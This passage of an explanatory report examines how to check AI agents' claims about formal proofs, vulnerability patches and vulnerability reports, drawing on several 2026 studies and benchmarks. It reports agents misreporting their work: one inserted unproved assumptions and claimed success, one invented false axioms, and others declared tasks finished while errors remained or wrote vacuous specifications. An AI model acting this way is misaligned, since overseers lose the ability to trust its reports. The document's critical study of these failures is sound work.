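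The audit also covers only one version of the service. If an agent changes the service every day, revision 212 may be out of date before the auditors finish. The firm could spend the same money on eight audits of 20 hours, each limited to the latest changes. Auditors would then have some chance to check a new function like the one Euler added, but they would have less time to notice that a change in one part of the service had opened a route to private files in another.

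## What a formal proof shows

Tests and audits don't show what a program does with inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification can cover every input because it produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. A proof can therefore directly support a claim that the code lacks a particular flaw. But it proves only what the specification states, which may be much narrower than "the code is secure".

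### Proving a small function

The file-sharing service shows a preview of each document by sending the first part of the file. One function decides how many bytes to send, given the file's size and a limit. If the size is less than the limit, it returns the size. Otherwise, it returns the limit. Its specification has three conditions:

1. The result is not greater than the size.
2. The result is not greater than the limit.
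3. The result equals either the size or the limit.

A verification tool turns the code and the specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to meet the specification. This function has two paths and three conditions, so there are six obligations. On the first path, the size is less than the limit and the result is the size. To prove condition 2 on this path, the tool has to show that the size is not greater than the limit.

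The tool passes this statement to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make it false. A size would have to be both less than and greater than the limit. No such number exists, so the solver proves the statement, or "discharges the obligation". It proves the other five obligations just as easily. Together, the six proofs show that the function meets its specification for every possible pair of numbers. If both numbers have 64 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test.

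If the agent had mistakenly returned the limit on both paths, the solver could have found a counterexample, such as a 300-byte file and a limit of 2,000. With those values, the service would have sent the 1,700 bytes after the file in memory, possibly including part of another user's file.

Loops need more work, because a solver can't check an unlimited number of repetitions one by one. Someone has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each repetition. For a loop that copies a file one byte at a time, the invariant could be "the first i bytes of the copy match the first i bytes of the original". A solver may also fail to prove a true statement, as we'd expect from Rice's theorem, so an unproved obligation doesn't show that the code is wrong.

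### Run-time errors, correctness and security

Proofs about the same function can differ greatly in strength.

| Claim about the preview | What a proof rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | Reading past the end of the file | Every preview is empty |
| Functional correctness | Sending the wrong number of bytes | A stranger sees the preview of a private file |
| Security against a stated attacker | A visitor without permission receiving any part of the file | An attack outside the threat model |

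A function that always returns zero never reads past the end of a file and meets conditions 1 and 2, so only condition 3 excludes it. None of the three conditions covers who is asking for the preview, so a function can meet all three on a page that skips the permission check.

### Why an untrusted agent can supply a proof

Finding a proof can take days of trial and error, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if an agent guesses or misunderstands the code, a working checker will reject any step that doesn't follow. In Lean, a programming language also used to write proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a sceptical firm can check a proof with more than one.

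Many tools for ordinary code rely instead on solvers, which are larger programs that the firm has to trust. The firm can still run them itself, on a computer the agent can't alter. In either case, the firm should read the statement the agent proved and look for assumptions the agent added to the proof.

### The Ada/SPARK study

*The Prover Is the Judge*, by Philipp (2026) of the German company secunet, describes the most extensive attempt so far to have agents write security software and prove properties of it. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, and wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The software they wrote included encryption methods, the protocols behind secure web connections and private networks, and a messaging client.

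Each agent started from a published standard or a plain-language description. It wrote tests, a specification, the code and hints for the solvers, then ran the tests and SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove. When a proof obligation failed, the agent tried to work out whether the code was wrong, a condition was missing or the solver needed help, then made a repair. A human supervisor directed the work and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proof steps.

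The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove verified all 49,280 of its proof obligations. These totals include a data structure that a person wrote (1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations), so the agents wrote about 75,900 lines.

The number of obligations doesn't show how strong the claims are, because even a simple calculation or array access can create one. Philipp reports functional correctness for several components, including hash functions (which compute digital fingerprints), AES encryption and X25519 key exchange. For every encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and for every communication protocol, the main result was only that the code has no run-time errors, and he didn't prove any protocol secure.

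### What the proofs missed

One defect was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The encoder packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for FrodoKEM's smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove completed every required proof despite the error. The smallest version also passed tests against published answers, but the same kind of test exposed the error in the larger versions.

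Philipp's table lists only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM. It would therefore be more accurate to say that nobody had specified what the encoder should compute than to call this a correct proof of a wrong specification, as Philipp does.

Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing a shared secret, a fingerprint of the earlier exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session identifier, in that order. The agent swapped the fingerprint and the letter. Again, every obligation passed. The two computers appeared to connect, because the opening steps don't use the derived keys. But when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted message failed.

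If both computers had run the agent's program, they would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed. The mistake made the program incompatible with the standard, though it didn't necessarily let an attacker in. But a proof that missed this swap could also have missed a more dangerous one.

A functional proof also doesn't rule out leaks through timing, like the one in the Django password check that revealed which user names existed. Philipp's team used the tools TIMECOP and dudect to check some of the encryption code for such leaks, and made the agents repair their code until it passed. Because these are tests, passing them doesn't prove that the code has no timing leaks.

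In the remaining failure, the agent reported success on a proof it hadn't completed. It was working on ML-KEM, another key-agreement method, and couldn't prove some obligations, so it inserted a command that tells GNATprove to assume a fact without proof. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid using the command this way. The agent later got around failed proofs by excluding many pieces of code from verification. A complete ban on exclusions wasn't practical because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

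Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) encountered the same behaviour on a larger scale in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. They asked an agent to recreate the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal. The agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the proof obligations. An audit found that 11 of the agent's proofs relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had invented, and 10 of these were false. Under one such axiom, any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on a curve. Another five proofs caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

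Sun and colleagues used a program to enforce one rule, that the agent must not change the specification it was proving, and the rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The rules against inventing axioms and breaking other proofs appeared only in the agent's instructions, and the agent violated both. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it was capable of doing the work honestly.

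The researchers then added automatic checks for these and other shortcuts, and the improved system completed the library. When they gave the same model the task without the checks or other support, it reported the task as finished while seven errors remained.

### Where a proved claim can still be false

Even if the agent is honest, a proved claim can be false because of an error in the specification, the assumptions about the machine, the unproved parts, or the tools.

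In libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, the code was right but the specification was wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports that the specification for ML-KEM used the wrong constant when rounding. In one setting, it turned zero into 832 instead of leaving it at zero. Symbolic Software argues that a finished proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. But the code didn't match it, so an attempt to finish the proof should have failed and exposed the mistake. If the code had contained the same error, the proof would have succeeded.

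A formal proof's guarantee can fail if its assumptions about the machine are wrong. The confidentiality proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 left processor timing out of its model, so the guarantee did not hold on real processors vulnerable to Spectre, even though the proof was still mathematically correct.

Compilers can cause a similar problem by turning code that always takes the same time into code whose timing depends on a secret, as Bhargavan explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), written for Cryspen. Cryspen therefore gives no formal guarantee against such leaks in the compiled program. Checking the source code can still reveal timing flaws. Verification work on Cryspen's code uncovered one called KyberSlash, which also affected other implementations of the same method, according to Bhargavan's slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*.

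Many of the known failures in verified software came from parts that nobody had proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and most involved the boundary between verified and unverified code. Similarly, researchers found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation steps, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

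That article also describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents wrote and proved in Lean. Another agent ran it on about 106 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But a 156-byte file labeled as containing several exabytes of data could crash it, because the agents had proved nothing about the code that reads archive files.

Part of a program can also look proved when it isn't. Symbolic Software found a false statement in libcrux that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. The documentation listed the module containing it as fully verified, but the default settings accepted the module's proofs without checking them.

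On the day Symbolic Software published these findings, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. His claim conflicts with the findings less than it seems to, because the code was right in the cases where the specification was wrong.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were errors in specifications or proofs. Those errors undermine the claim that the code is verified, but they are vulnerabilities in the usual sense only if someone can exploit the running program. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in open dispute with Cryspen.

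The proof tools have flaws too. The test of lean-zip also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let its kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and any other statement can be proved from a false one. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, that relied on this flaw. The developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a report. An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both Lean's flaw and a different one in nanoda.

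Listing a proof's assumptions would have exposed another false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

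Proofs still have value despite these cases. Over nine years of use, users and developers have found bugs in HACL*, an older verified library that Bhargavan helped build. He reports that two were in its specifications and most of the others were in unverified code. Attempting a proof can also reveal a bug. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a hash function that sometimes returned wrong bytes when a program requested its output in several pieces. The verifiers found the bug during the proof, and the library's developers found it separately by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

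### What a proof costs

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that proving the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for about every 435 lines. That total includes the development of tools and methods. About 11 of the person-years were specific to seL4.

Philipp estimates that using agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40. For FrodoKEM, a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write comparable code and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it involves only one junior developer. The claim proved is also much weaker than the one proved for seL4,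 so we can't directly compare the effort the two proofs took.

Sun and colleagues' final run on curve25519-dalek took 11.4 hours and cost $467 in model fees. The earlier run with the invented axioms had cost $1,452. The original developers had reported five months of work by three people. Here too, a ratio of human time to model time would be misleading, because people had already written the main specifications, supplied a library of mathematical facts and chosen the order of the proofs. The finished proof doesn't rule out timing leaks or show that the specifications are the right ones.

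One practical advantage of a proof over an audit, when an agent changes the code every day, is that the firm can rerun the proof tool on each new version, although a full run of Philipp's collection takes hours. Cryspen also reruns its proofs when the code changes, but the automatic runs skipped slow modules, so the unchecked statement in libcrux remained.

### When the agent also writes the specification

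If an agent works from the mistaken assumption that any logged-in user may download any file, it can put that assumption into the specification as easily as into its tests. A proof that the code meets the specification would then make the mistake look verified.

An agent can also leave the specification almost empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and the verification language Dafny to recreate an earlier system for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts at simple programming problems, but about 95 percent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. Dafny had checked such things as whether the program would finish, and had assumed the expected test results instead of proving them. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs referred to a definition in a separate specification. That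 figure somewhat understates the share of useful proofs, because a condition written directly into the program can also be meaningful.

The researchers' own system required such a reference, and 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can cover the right property but be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any result that isn't negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

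Models' success at formal verification varies widely with the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus filled in the missing proof hints for 68 percent of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, and that later models did substantially better. On a newer set of more than 12,000 problems, where the model must write both code and proof from a specification, the pass rate in Lean was 27 percent at release. Vempaty and colleagues cite much lower scores on difficult programming problems in VeriContest, a Rust benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 5.5 percent of them from start to finish, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 1.9 percent, with one attempt each. The agents in the Ada/SPARK study did much better, partly because they could keep repairing their work and partly because much of it only had to be free of run-time errors.

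The specifications in benchmarks can be wrong too. *AxDafny* (2026) introduced 250 competition problems with formal specifications, and a language model that reviewed them flagged 14 specifications as not matching the original problem. The researchers corrected those, but a reviewing model can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the specification.

Reading a specification is easier than reading the whole program. A main theorem about lean-zip takes only a few lines and states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. But a reader has to notice that the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it.

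People can also test a specification before anyone tries to prove that code meets it. VeriContest includes a check that turns the specification into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers to see whether it rejects the wrong ones. For encryption, the right answers come from a published standard, and Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications.

The file-sharing firm has no such standard, so it has to decide for itself who may see what. It could list a dozen situations, such as a stranger opening a private preview or a former client using an old link, and mark each as allowed or forbidden. If the specification conflicts with the list, the firm needs to correct one of them before the agent starts on the proof.

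## Checking a claim that a vulnerability has been fixed

In the file-sharing service, any user could open other people's files by changing the number in a download link. Suppose the agent adds a permission check and reports that it has fixed the problem. The report is right if the patch meets three conditions:

1. It closes every route to the flaw. Changing the number must also fail on the preview page and anywhere else the service sends out files.
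2. It keeps the intended behaviour. Owners, and the people they shared a file with, can still open it.
3. It adds no new flaw.

A patch can meet two of these conditions and miss the third. Switching off downloads and previews would stop the attack, but nobody could use the service. Adding a check only to the download page would leave the preview page open to attack. And if the new check pasted the visitor's name into a database command, an attacker could choose a name that contains another command.

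A patch can block one input but not its variants (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, *CWE-bench*, 2026), so repeating the original attack can't show that the flaw is gone.

### Blocking an input or removing the cause

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from Spring AI, a library for adding AI features to Java programs. Spring AI passed some user text to an evaluator, a component that runs expressions as code, so an attacker who sent the right text could run commands on the server. The two models 1Password tested often responded by escaping certain characters, marking them so that the evaluator treats them as plain text. This blocked the known malicious input, but the evaluator could still run dangerous expressions, and a different input might still reach it. 1Password prefers to replace the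 evaluator with a restricted one that is safe to use on such text.

The filter needs much more checking than the restricted evaluator. A reviewer has to show that no possible text gets past the filter, and has to repeat that work whenever someone adds another way for text to reach the evaluator. With the restricted evaluator, the reviewer only has to establish what it can do. A filter without gaps would still meet the first condition, so a patch of this kind can be correct, but that is hard to confirm.

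### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What a pass shows | A bad patch that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The patched program compiles | The change is valid code | One that does nothing |
| The supplied exploit fails | One attack no longer works | One that protects downloads but not previews |
| The existing tests pass | Features that have tests still work | The same patch, if no test tries to open a stranger's preview |
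| Variants of the exploit fail | Similar attacks fail too | One that also locks out invited users |
| Behaviour matches a trusted fix | Ordinary requests get the right response | One with a gap that none of the requests reaches |
| An expert agrees | Someone has looked for the cause and for other routes | One whose gap the expert overlooks |

The ranking assumes that each check is done in addition to the earlier ones. Existing tests alone, for example, give little evidence about an attack.

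Expert review comes last because an expert can consider routes that no test input has reached. But experts disagree. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes. These were ordinary bug fixes, and reviewers could object to code quality alone, so the figure doesn't measure how often experts misjudge security patches. But it suggests that one expert's rejection doesn't prove that a patch fails.

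### How the score depends on the check

SEC-bench is a benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The agent receives the code, an input that triggers the flaw, and a report from a sanitizer, a tool that detects forbidden memory access while a program runs. A patch passes if the supplied input no longer causes an error. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool Codex, passed 97.3 percent of these tasks.

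There are two reasons to doubt the agent's score. About 22 percent of its patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the model may have seen in training. And 81 percent of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report, which shows where the program failed but not necessarily why. In 92 tasks, the developers fixed the vulnerability without changing any of the listed functions, but the agent still changed one in 64 percent of those tasks.

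One of these tasks involved mruby, which runs programs written in Ruby. Its compiler translates a program, and its virtual machine runs the translation. When a call has 15 or more arguments (values passed to a function), the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes didn't, and the virtual machine then read an ordinary value as if it were the address of a list. The developers corrected the condition that determines when to pack the arguments. The agent instead made one routine in the virtual machine check that it had received a list.

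After the agent's patch, the supplied exploit stopped working, but a similar call to another routine still triggered the flaw. Also, when the first argument was a list, the patched program mistook it for the full set of arguments and gave a wrong answer without warning.

Shen and colleagues built their own benchmark, PatchBench, from 213 tasks in which the correct repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. Close copies of the developers' fixes then disappeared from GPT-5.6 Sol's patches. Each patch had to pass a stricter check:

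1. Fuzzers generate variants of the supplied exploit. One fuzzer follows the exploit's path through the program and then branches off, and it contributed a median of 33 new variants per flaw. A conventional fuzzer contributed 4.
2. The patched program runs all the variants, and none may cause a sanitizer error.
3. The patched program runs harmless inputs, and its output must match that of a version with a reference fix, which the researchers had checked by hand.
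4. The project's own tests must pass if they pass with the reference fix.

| Result on PatchBench | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | GPT-5 (OpenHands) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (OpenHands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied exploit fails | 97.2% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 77.9% |
| Variants fail too | 81.7% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Behaviour is preserved | 70.9% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 64.8% |
| Passes the whole check | 59.2% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 44.1% |

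SEC-bench and PatchBench contain different tasks, so we can't simply subtract 59.2 from 97.3. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both when the only requirement was to stop the supplied exploit. On PatchBench, its patches stopped the exploit in 207 tasks and passed the whole check in 126. The other 81 patches would have counted as repairs under the older standard.

About half of those 81 patches added a check near the crash, such as a length limit, but left other ways to trigger the same flaw. Other failures were cruder. For example, an agent called Buttercup prevented a memory error in the network-analysis program nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

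The older standard, which judges a fix by whether it stops the supplied exploit, can also rank agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped far more of the supplied exploits than Gemini 3.5 Flash but repaired slightly fewer flaws. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $15 per task, its score rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, with no further gain at $25.

The stricter check still misses some bad patches. A manual review found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed it left part of the cause in place. Excluding these would lower Codex's pass rate from 59.2 percent to about 55 percent. But PatchBench leaves out flaws that an agent could work out how to fix by following the crash report, so agents may do much better on typical flaws.

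A firm that has just received a patch also lacks the trusted fix that the benchmark uses for comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. In mruby, that comparison would treat the vulnerable program's wrong answers as correct, so it could count a proper repair as a change for the worse.

### Other measurements of AI repairs

Researchers knew before PatchBench that testing a patch against a single exploit was a weak check. In April 2025, Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws that fuzzers had found in C and C++ programs. It tests a patch with further fuzzing and compares the patched program's internal state with that of a correctly repaired version. Shen and colleagues argue that this fuzzing rarely produces new attacks on the original flaw, and that two correct programs can reach the same output through different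 internal states. Agents were much weaker when this work began. Meta cites an earlier Google system that fixed 15 percent of the flaws in Google's own collection.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* measured progress in repairing 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in which the team finished in the top three. In an earlier study, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of them. The best combinations of agent and model in early 2026 repaired about 45, and the weakest about 36.

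Team Atlanta also reports that the share of apparently successful patches that were correct rose from about 62 percent for the older agent to about 80 percent for the best newer ones. Dividing the number of correct patches by these shares implies that about 53 patches looked successful in the earlier study and about 56 in 2026. Counting apparent successes would therefore have shown a gain of about three patches, when the number of correct patches rose by about twelve.

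CWE-bench, from November 2026, has the newest results and a harder task. The agent receives a project and its threat model, and must find the planted flaws as well as repair them. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1 percent of single attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2 percent. With four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once in 79.2 percent of tasks, but the extra attempts help a firm only if it can tell which patches are correct.

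### Tests that reject good repairs

A check can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, the write-up of another benchmark, CVE-Bench, reports in a correction dated 28 May 2026 that five of the benchmark's security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one. After the author corrected the tests, every model's score rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between models from different families became statistically significant.

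These errors are easy to make because test writers usually have one particular fix in mind. For the numbered links, a test might require the error message "access denied". A patch that returns "file not found" would fail, though it protects the file equally well and doesn't reveal that the file exists. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the same problem while building CWE-bench, and replaced checks that depended on the structure of their own fix with checks of the code's behaviour.

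If a benchmark has both kinds of error, they partly cancel out in the overall score. That score may then be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help someone deciding about one patch.

### The 1Password study

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, is the best-known and most disputed study of AI repairs. The password manager company 1Password published it on 6 August 2026 as the first project of its new research team. The study covers six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, Spring AI, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ and Google's Gemini CLI. They became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Each official fix was complicated and affected several files, functions or routes.

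The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each flaw under three working arrangements, from a single attempt to free exploration. They used nine prompts per flaw, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. Twenty attempts at each combination of arrangement and prompt produced 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Both models then graded the remaining 6,080 patches against the official fixes, and the researchers averaged the grades.

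| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw, kept the behaviour and added no new flaw | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw and added no new one, but wrongly changed the behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* breaks down the last row. The original flaw remained in 51.5 percent of patches, and 4.5 percent added a new one. These shares add up to 56.0 percent, which is about 2.1 points more than the row's total, so about 2.1 percent of patches must have both kept the original flaw and added a new one.

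A patch and its automated validation cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. Neither price includes confirming that the patch blocks every route to the vulnerability and keeps the intended behaviour, a step 1Password calls "itself a nontrivial task".

### What the critics objected to

The result spread quickly in the trade press. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, led with the overall failure rate, as was typical. In September, the security company Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Trail of Bits has an interest in the question because it works with OpenAI on a programme that uses AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes in the first week, and the 1Password paper criticises two of the programme's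 patches. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, writes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that 1Password's authors had also worked there.

The 26.0 percent rate of clean repairs is an average across prompts with correct and incorrect information, and a different mix from the one the researchers chose would have changed it. 1Password reports 31 percent clean repairs when all the information was correct and 15 percent when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the repair. By these figures, correct information in every prompt would have raised the average by only five percentage points.

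flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, gives a similar figure for wrong guidance, 15.2 percent, but 65.0 percent for correct guidance. The two accounts may be counting different prompts or outcomes, and neither explains the gap. Until someone does, it's unclear how much the misleading prompts lowered the score. Including some of them was reasonable, since real vulnerability reports also get causes wrong, but the average describes real use only if bad information is about as common there.

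1Password accepts that using default settings and limiting costs may have held the models back. The PatchBench results suggest that a larger budget alone would change little, but they don't cover better tools or instructions to test each patch more thoroughly.

The grader is a more serious problem. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automated grades matched the authors' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. Some of those disagreements may be about which of the study's five categories a patch belongs in, so this doesn't mean that a third of the patches were wrongly passed or failed. But two errors are well documented:

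- The Linux maintainers' first fix for the kernel flaw, known as Copy Fail, contained a counting error that they corrected soon afterwards. The graders used the uncorrected fix as their model answer. A later comparison with the corrected code found the same error in 248 AI patches, of which the graders had caught 24. Counting the other 224 as new flaws would raise the share of patches that add one from 4.5 to about 8 percent.
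- In Chrome, about 40 percent of the patches that used the right general design had moved the vulnerability to another part of the code instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these as clean repairs.

Both errors make the agents look better than they were. So flyingpenguin is right that the published figures are unreliable, but this isn't evidence that the agents were better than 1Password claimed. The post also accuses 1Password of deliberate disinformation, which seems unlikely because the authors described both errors in their own paper and released the patches.

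The study also has no human baseline, because no developers attempted the same repairs with the same information. flyingpenguin notes that the maintainers' first fix was also faulty in the two projects where the paper allows a comparison. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, particularly as they drew attention because something had gone wrong. A baseline would help a firm decide whether an agent or a person should write its patches. It matters less for deciding whether to believe an agent that reports a fix, because a low success rate is a reason to check the patch however well people would have done.

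Hussain criticizes the paper's research standards. The paper claims that little earlier work exists but doesn't cite AutoPatchBench, and it uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and inconsistencies. The original hypothesis differs between the paper and the blog post. In the paper, it was that more than 30 percent of cases would result in failures or new flaws, while in the post it was that more than 67 percent would succeed. By contrast, Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, praised the study's "very scientific approach".

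### 1Password's reply

1Password revised its post in October 2026, after flyingpenguin complained that the original title left out the word "complex". The new title includes the phrase "complex, novel vulnerabilities" and presents the study as being about the quality of information that models receive. 1Password now states repeatedly that the averages include inaccurate prompts, and it names stronger verification as a useful next question. A note adds that Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, did not take part in the 26 October update.

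The revised post keeps the main figures, including 26.0 and 53.9 percent, and doesn't mention how often the grader agreed with human reviewers. It therefore addresses the complaint about how 1Password presented the result better than the complaint about how 1Password measured it. The post also includes advice from Anthropic, which makes one of the tested models. Anthropic believes that patch generation has outpaced verification, that people should verify patches by running them, and that specialists in the code should do the final review.

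### Facts and definitions

To help settle parts of this dispute, specialists could grade a random sample of the released patches without knowing which model wrote them. This would show how far off the automated grades are and in which direction. Researchers could also rerun the experiment with accurate prompts and better tools, or give the same six flaws to human developers. Anyone can already repeat the recount of the kernel patches with the published data.

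Other parts are about what "fixed" means, and more data wouldn't resolve them. The same set of patches gives very different success rates under different definitions:

| What "fixed" means | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| The original flaw is gone | 48.5% |
| The flaw is gone and the patch adds no new one | 46.1% |
| The patch also keeps the intended behaviour | 26.0% |

All three figures rely on the disputed grader and count fragile patches, such as the character filter in Spring AI, as repairs. 1Password found that more than a third of the patches that removed the flaw without adding another were fragile. Excluding these too would lower the 46.1 percent figure to below 31 percent.

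The right definition of "fixed" depends on what the owner needs. Suppose the file-sharing firm learns about the numbered links on a Friday evening. A patch that switches off all downloads and previews fails the strictest definition, but the firm may be glad to have it until Monday. The agent should report that downloads and previews are off, so that nobody closes the ticket as fixed.

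## Checking a claim that a vulnerability exists

Agents can now write a vulnerability report in minutes, often about software that their users have never worked on. The software's maintainers then have to triage the report and check that the flaw exists before anyone can repair it.

### Following one report

Suppose a stranger's agent examines the file-sharing service and sends the firm a report headed "Critical: anyone can read private files through the export page". A short script comes with it. The script logs in, asks the export page for file 1042 and prints somebody else's document. A maintainer might handle the report like this:

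1. The maintainer runs the script on a test copy of the version named in the report. It prints the document, so the export page really does send it out.
2. The maintainer asks whether this is a vulnerability. The script turns out to log in as an administrator, and the firm's threat model lets administrators open every file because they handle backups. An attacker who already has that access gains nothing. But the script still works when the maintainer switches it to an ordinary account, so the flaw is real after all.
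3. The maintainer looks for duplicates. Someone reported the preview page a week ago, and both pages might rely on the same faulty check. The maintainer installs the preview fix on the test copy and runs the script again. It still prints the document, so the export page needs its own repair.
4. The maintainer judges the severity. The agent wrote "critical", but only customers on a paid plan can reach the export page, so the firm settles on "high".
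5. The firm repairs the page and tests the repair with variants of the script.
6. The firm decides whom to tell and when. For software that users install themselves, the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Running the script settled whether the export page sends out other people's files. Running it again helped to rule out a duplicate and test the fix. But the script couldn't show what administrators should be able to do, how serious the flaw was or when to tell customers. A hurried maintainer might also have rejected the report after seeing the administrator's login, even though the report's claim was true.

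Some demonstrations are much harder to dispute. Anthropic describes an exploit that its model Mythos built for wolfSSL, an encryption library. The exploit let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website, so a fake site could pass as a bank's. Preventing such forgery is one of the library's main purposes, and it's hard to think of a threat model in which it would be acceptable.

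At the other extreme, Stenberg describes reports in which an AI model combines curl's options in a sequence that nobody is likely to use. The maintainers can reproduce the unexpected behavior, but they now classify more of these cases as ordinary bugs.

### How the reports to curl changed

curl used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports. Once AI tools made reports easy to generate, many people sent in flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects one example. The function it blamed was not in the program, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging session it quoted had never taken place.

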